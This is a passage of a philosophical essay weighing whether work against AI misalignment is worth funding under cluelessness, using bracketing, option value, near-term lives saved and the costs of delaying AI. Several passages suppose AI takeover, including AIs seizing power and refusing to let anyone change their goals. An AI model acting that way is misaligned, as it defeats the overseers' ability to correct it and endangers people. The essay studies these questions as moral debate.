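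Vinding argues that research has an advantage over direct projects because research can correct its own mistakes. This advantage holds if we accept graded preferences. Under the maximality rule, we would also have to show that the side effects of research are small, which neither Vinding nor anyone else has done.

Capacity-building also competes with direct work on misalignment for money and people. DiGiovanni says that anyone who thinks only cautious strategies like saving are justified should pursue those instead of more popular projects that depend on arbitrary judgements. How long it makes sense to wait depends on when lock-in might happen. If the chance of lock-in is 10% each year, money saved for five years has to do at least 1.7 times as much good as money spent today, ignoring what we might learn about whether the project helps or harms. If the chance is 20%, it has to do about three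 times as much.

But successors can use what we leave them only if they have some influence. Tomasik thinks the main danger of leaving decisions to the future is that future decision-makers may not share our values, rather than that they will lack intelligence. A takeover by misaligned AI would be an extreme case of this. So people who rely on their successors have a reason to want someone to prevent takeover, even if they think their own money would do more good in research or savings.

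### Does survival keep options open?

Supporters of reducing existential risk often say that we don't need to know whether the future will be good, because later generations can learn more and change course only if humanity survives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz found that the option not to settle space adds only a little value, but survivors could correct many other mistakes, such as mistreating digital minds.

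After an AI takeover, humans would lose these options, but the AIs might have them instead. For impartial welfare, the important thing is whether whoever is in control would use them well. Suppose that filling space with a certain kind of digital mind is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, and nobody knows which yet. A civilisation that does it without checking has an EV of 0. One that finds out first, and goes ahead only if it is good, has an EV of 50. If h is the chance that humans would do this and a is the chance that the AIs would, the advantage of human control is

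50 × (h − a)

With h set at 20%:

| After the takeover | Chance that the AIs would check and act on the answer | Advantage of human control |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs fix their original goals and don't care about welfare | 0% | 10 |
| The AIs sometimes reconsider how they treat other minds | 10% | 5 |
| The AIs are as open to change as humans | 20% | 0 |
| The AIs are more open to change than humans | 40% | −10 |

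If the takeover leaves no civilisation at all, the advantage is also 10. The top row seems the most likely of the four if AIs seize power mainly to protect their goals, since they would have a strong reason not to let anyone change those goals. This gives some support to human control, although estimating h − a raises many of the same questions as comparing the two futures directly.

Preventing takeover also doesn't keep options open if humans soon lock in their own values. In DiGiovanni's model of AI control, the benevolent and malevolent futures are both locked in, so shifting probability from takeover to either of them replaces one locked-in future with another. A dictator with perfectly aligned AI could be as hard to correct as an AI that had taken over.

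We also cannot assume that later generations will repair any damage our work does. DiGiovanni points out that some harm may be irreversible by the time they understand it, and that they may not share our aims. So the argument from options favours work that delays every kind of lock-in, or keeps power divided, over work that only ensures the first superintelligent AI obeys its owners.

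## If long-run effects are set aside, is there still reason to prevent misalignment?

None of these rules overcomes our ignorance of the far future. We could instead accept that ignorance and use bracketing, which means choosing by the effects we can evaluate and setting aside those we are clueless about. For example, if a bednet may save a child, and we have no idea whether its effects over the next million years are good or bad, perhaps we should buy it for the child's sake.

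*Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton, DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé, turns the idea into a formal theory. Its main example is Mogensen's choice between bednets and Make-A-Wish. Future people get 50 units of welfare if natural resources last and −100 if they run out. Suppose the chance that they run out is 30% if we grant the wish, and anywhere from 10% to 80% if we buy bednets, because saving lives affects population growth:

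| | Child at risk of malaria | Sick child | Future people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 10 | 0 | −70 to 35 | −60 to 45 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

If we count everyone, the two options are incomparable. But the comparison is unclear only for future people. If we set them aside, bednets win by 10 to 1. (The published example uses a range of 30% to 80%. With those numbers, bednets are never better for future people than the wish, so the comparison isn't unclear for them and bracketing gives no answer. The range here starts at 10% to avoid this.)

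Someone who brackets the unknown effects can agree that neither option is better overall and still think we ought to choose the bednets. They don't have to assume that the unknown effects cancel out. If those effects did cancel out, bednets would have the higher expected value.

### Bottom-up and top-down

There are two ways to decide what to set aside, and they can lead to different conclusions. Suppose two policies affect three people, and the results depend on whether the summer is wet or dry. We can't assign a probability to either kind of summer.

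| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, wet summer | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Policy A, dry summer | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Policy B, wet summer | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Policy B, dry summer | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In bottom-up bracketing, we compare the options for one person at a time. Person 1 is clearly better off under A. A is better for person 2 only if the chance of a wet summer is above two-thirds, and for person 3 only if it is below one-third, so the comparison is unclear for both. We therefore set persons 2 and 3 aside and choose A, even though B produces 9 more units of welfare whatever the weather.

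In top-down bracketing, we find the largest groups whose total welfare we can compare. We should choose an act if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one. Here the largest group is all three people, so we choose B. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version because it never contradicts a clear comparison of total welfare.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the other version. This pseudonymous essay, which came joint second in the competition on DiGiovanni's argument, claims that our reasons to help come from individuals, not from totals. Person 1 could complain if we chose B. Given what we know, neither of the others could complain if we chose A, because neither policy is clearly better for them.

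The essay supports this with an infinite line of people, one at every whole-number level of welfare. If everyone gains 100 units, there is still exactly one person at every level, so a comparison that ignores who is who would show no difference, although everyone is better off. This is a good reason to keep track of individuals, but we can do that and still notice that persons 2 and 3 are certain to gain 10 units between them from B.

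In comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, one of the judges questioned whether A is worse for nobody. Suppose "Twiggy" names whoever would end up with 20 units under B. A is certain to be worse for Twiggy, so whether anyone has a complaint depends on how we identify people.

### People who might never exist

The judges' other main objection was that bottom-up bracketing may rarely help in practice. Even helping an old lady across the road changes who is born. Clifton imagines Alice, who will have a happy life if we do A and will never exist if we do B. If we count not existing as zero welfare, A is better for Alice. But B is better for vast numbers of other possible people for the same reason, and we can't tell which group has more at stake, so we are clueless again.

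*Impartial Partially* replied that this is sometimes the right answer. Suppose A would save Mel from malaria, which is worth 5 units, but might also bring Alice into a life worth −10, with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1. The total expected value is then between −5 and 5, and either choice is permissible. If Alice's life could instead turn out good or bad, she has no clear stake, and we should save Mel. This defence of the theory is reasonable, but it implies that bracketing may give us little guidance about real choices.

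We could get more guidance by evaluating regions of space and time instead of people, for example by asking what happens in a particular village over the next ten years, whoever lives there. In a summary of *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Clifton thinks this version is much more likely to guide action, but he admits that regions don't seem to matter morally. DiGiovanni tends to think in terms of moments in people's lives, which matter morally but bring back the problem of clear reasons on both sides.

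He also worries that the way we group effects is arbitrary. We can say that a bednet clearly saves lives and that its other effects are unclear. We can also pick out one possible future with an astronomical number of happy people, say that the bednet makes it slightly less likely, and call everything else unclear. Only the first grouping favours buying the bednet. Impartial Partially answers that we should fix the units in advance, by considering each person's whole life.

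Top-down bracketing considers all the largest groups that give a clear verdict, rather than hand-picked ones, but their verdicts can conflict. Suppose a campaign against meat increases farmed animals' welfare by 10 units and reduces wild animals' welfare by between 1 and 30, because less farming leaves more habitat for wild animals, many of which have bad lives. The total effect is between −20 and 9, so the two groups together give no clear verdict. Taken separately, the effect on farmed animals favours the campaign and the effect on wild animals counts against it, so bracketing doesn't settle the question.

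Both versions can also produce circular rankings, because different comparisons leave out different people. Kollin and colleagues avoid money pumps by first ruling out any plan that ordinary expected-value comparisons would give us a reason to abandon. They don't yet have a satisfactory account of when to gather information. A commenter on Clifton's summary worried that people who bracket would stick to familiar problems and never learn about the ones they set aside.

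### Bracketing between moral views

In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), DiGiovanni applies the same idea to moral views. He wants to explain why we shouldn't kick a puppy, given that the long-run effects of doing so are also unclear. (It might upset a bystander enough to make them work harder at an AI safety job, which might help or harm.)

Suppose someone gives 90% of their weight to impartial welfare and 10% to following their conscience. The kick scores somewhere between −1,000 and 1,000 on the first view and −10 on the second. The weighted total runs from

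0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × (−10) = −901

to

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × (−10) = 899,

so cluelessness about welfare spreads to the whole decision. DiGiovanni's solution is to set aside the view that gives no answer and follow the others. He thinks the boundaries between moral views are less arbitrary than those between effects, because we already make decisions under moral uncertainty by asking what each view recommends.

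This makes sense of ordinary morality, but it doesn't clearly count against longtermism. The view that we should maximise EV using our best guesses does give an answer, so it still has to be weighed. On Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate, $100 spent on AI saves a million lives in expectation. Someone who gave the EV-maximising view only 1% of their weight would still count that as 10,000 lives, if value can be compared across views at all. DiGiovanni isn't sure it would be a mistake to follow the view with the highest stakes, but he leans towards acting on near-term effects because he thinks the reasons for doing that are stronger.

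### Is AI a near-term risk?

Kollin and colleagues expect bracketing to favour helping people soon over trying to improve the far future. A commenter on *Bracketing Cluelessness* pointed out that many people who work on AI risk think AI could soon kill the people whom bednets now protect. Preventing those deaths would be a near-term benefit.

We can estimate it by replacing the future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's calculation with the 8 billion people alive today. They assumed that $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, which would save an expected 80,000 people, or 0.008 per $100. This is about a third of what bednets achieve. But they chose a deliberately low probability of catastrophe:

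| Probability of catastrophe | Share prevented by $1 billion | Share of people killed | Present lives per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | All | 0.008 |
| 1% | 1% | All | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1% | All | 0.8 |
| 10% | 1% | One-tenth | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.01% | All | 0.008 |

Counting only people alive today, work to reduce misalignment is expected to save as many lives per dollar as bednets if $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one in 32,000. If the risk is 1%, the work is about three times as good as bednets. It would compare less well if the catastrophe came late in the century, when many people alive today will already have died. The comparison also slightly overstates the case for AI work, because bednets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

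DiGiovanni replied to the commenter that we would need to show both that some particular project lowers the risk and that it helps more than the alternatives. As with AI control, he doubts that we can show the first.

Bracketing doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose the risk is 10%, and spending $1 billion could have any effect from a 0.5% relative increase in that risk to a 1% relative decrease. The effect of each $100 then ranges from 0.4 lives lost to 0.8 lives saved. Because it is unclear whether the spending helps or harms any given person alive today, we would have to set all of them aside, just like future people. Bednets are different, because a child who receives a net gains far more from it than they could lose from any effect the purchase has on AI risk. So bracketing tends to favour large benefits to a few people over tiny changes in everyone's chances of survival, unless we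 are confident that those changes are good.

Even if a project lowers the risk, DiGiovanni expects it would be hard to show that it does more near-term good than the best work on animal welfare, though he is less confident about this. Animal welfare work has unclear side effects too. Another commenter calculated that stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter improves their welfare by the equivalent of 0.136 years of healthy human life per kilogram. If people respond to higher prices by eating farmed fish instead, each kilogram replaced changes the welfare of soil animals by the equivalent of 364 years. The effect on soil animals would then exceed the benefit to shrimp even if only 0.04% of consumption switched, and the commenter didn't know whether that effect would be good or bad. The calculation weights each animal by the square root of its number of neurons, which is controversial, but it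 shows that near-term effects can also be hard to evaluate.

### What delay costs people now alive

Work against misalignment sometimes means slowing AI down, which people alive today may have reason to oppose. Barnett argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity could almost certainly transform medicine, perhaps curing ageing. The economist Chad Jones has pointed out that if we delayed AI, many people would die waiting for such treatments. Barnett thinks people who put the risk of extinction below about 15% have good reason, for their own sake, to want AI sooner.

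Let L be the number of years an average person has left without advanced AI, G the extra years they can expect if AI goes well, and q the chance that it kills everyone. Building AI now gives them (1 − q) × (L + G) years, and never building it gives them L. The two are equal when

q = G ÷ (L + G)

For someone who expects to live another 40 years, a 15% risk of death is worth taking if survival would add more than about 7 years of life. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban, at least for people who care only about how long they can expect to live.

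A temporary delay is different. Waiting for one year affects an average person in three ways:

- If the delay lowers the risk by r, they gain r × (L + G) years.
- If AI kills everyone anyway, it does so a year later, which is worth q years.
- They might die during the year and miss the treatments. About 0.75% of people die each year, so this costs 0.0075 × (1 − q) × G years.

The delay therefore breaks even when r is about

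[0.0075 × (1 − q) × G − q] ÷ (L + G)

Here is what this means if L is 40 and, in the last column, the risk is 10%:

| Extra years if AI goes well | Highest risk worth taking, compared with never building AI | Fall in risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | None |
| 40 | 50% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 100 | 71% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 96% | 0.6 percentage points |

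Even with a thousand extra years of life at stake, a one-year delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from 10% to 9.3%. Someone could accept Barnett's and Jones's point about the value of medical progress and still support a short pause if they thought safety researchers would use the time well. The case for delay is stronger for people who would not trade a large risk of dying soon for a chance of living to 1,000.

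Alignment work that causes no delay avoids the third effect. If it lowers the risk at all, people alive today gain, and they gain more if AI would extend their lives. For someone with 40 years left to live, preventing a death from AI saves 80 years instead of 40 if AI would add another 40. So the hope of longer lives, which counts against delay, makes this work more valuable. If the work also speeds up AI, people get life-extending treatments sooner but have less time to make AI safe.

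More surprisingly, both versions of bracketing would oppose a one-year pause in the following case. Suppose we keep the 40 extra years and the 10% risk, and the pause could lower that risk by as much as two percentage points or, because careless developers catch up, raise it by as much as one. For a 20-year-old with 60 years left and a 0.1% chance of dying within the year, the pause is worth between −0.9 and 2.1 years. Since it could help or harm them, bracketing sets them aside. A 95-year-old with three years left and a 30% chance of dying loses 10 or 11 years on every estimate. Only very old people are clearly helped or harmed by the pause, so the harm to them decides the matter. That seems odd when everyone else's life may depend on the pause too.

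### Duties to avoid endangering people

People can have reasons to prevent misalignment that don't depend on total welfare. Most of us think it is wrong to expose others to a serious risk of death without their consent, even if the expected benefits are large. A company that builds an AI it can't control might expose everyone to such a risk. The duty not to impose that risk doesn't depend on whether later generations would be happy or how well AIs would use the galaxy.

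Such duties apply most directly to the people creating the danger, so they give an AI developer a reason to test a system carefully or not to build it. A donor who has endangered nobody may still have a reason to protect potential victims, but that reason is usually weaker and competes with reasons to protect people from other dangers, such as malaria. Parents who want their children to grow up safely have a reason to care about preventing AI misalignment even if they accept no theory of impartial welfare.

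Some moral views extend these duties to future people without requiring an estimate of the whole future's value. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we should make people happy but have no duty to create happy people. Someone who agrees with him can ignore the trillions of people who might never exist and still object to harming anyone who does or will exist. On this view, an AI takeover would be wrong because it killed or oppressed people, but a peaceful extinction that everyone chose would wrong nobody.

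But a duty against causing harm can't cover every distant effect of an act, or it would forbid nearly everything we do. We could limit it to harms that we can foresee through processes we understand. This limited duty would clearly forbid releasing an AI that had repeatedly tried to kill people in tests. It gives less support to general work on alignment, since we would still need evidence that a particular project makes such harms less likely. Alignment researchers also have to consider whether they are endangering people themselves, for instance by making AI easier to misuse.

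### Should we spread our bets?

Someone who finds several of these views plausible might divide their resources among them. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it made its grant to OpenAI, calls this worldview diversification. A foundation might spend some of its money on the far future, some on people in poverty and some on animals. He argues that this can produce more expected value than backing only the worldview that looks best, because the first million dollars spent on a cause usually achieves more than the hundredth.

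Suppose there are ten causes, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and the good done by each rises with the square root of the money it gets. A foundation has 10 units of money:

| Allocation | Total value |
|---|---|
| Everything to the best cause | 15.8 |
| An equal amount to each | 14.0 |
| 74% to the best and about 3% to each of the others | 18.4 |

Spreading the money helps, although an equal split does worse than backing the best cause alone.

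This argument works for someone with a modest best guess that work against misalignment does good, but not for someone who is clueless about whether it does. If the best cause's multiplier could be anywhere from −5 to 5, giving it 74% of the money adds between −13.6 and 13.6. A smaller share narrows the range, but zero stays inside it, so impartial welfare gives no more reason to spend 3% on the cause than to spend nothing.

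Someone who is clueless about long-run effects could still fund work on misalignment for other reasons, such as protecting people alive today. They would then need to ask which projects do that best. They might prefer fixing a known danger in a system that millions of people already use, with effects they can check within a few years, to funding a project whose main benefit depends on who settles the galaxy.
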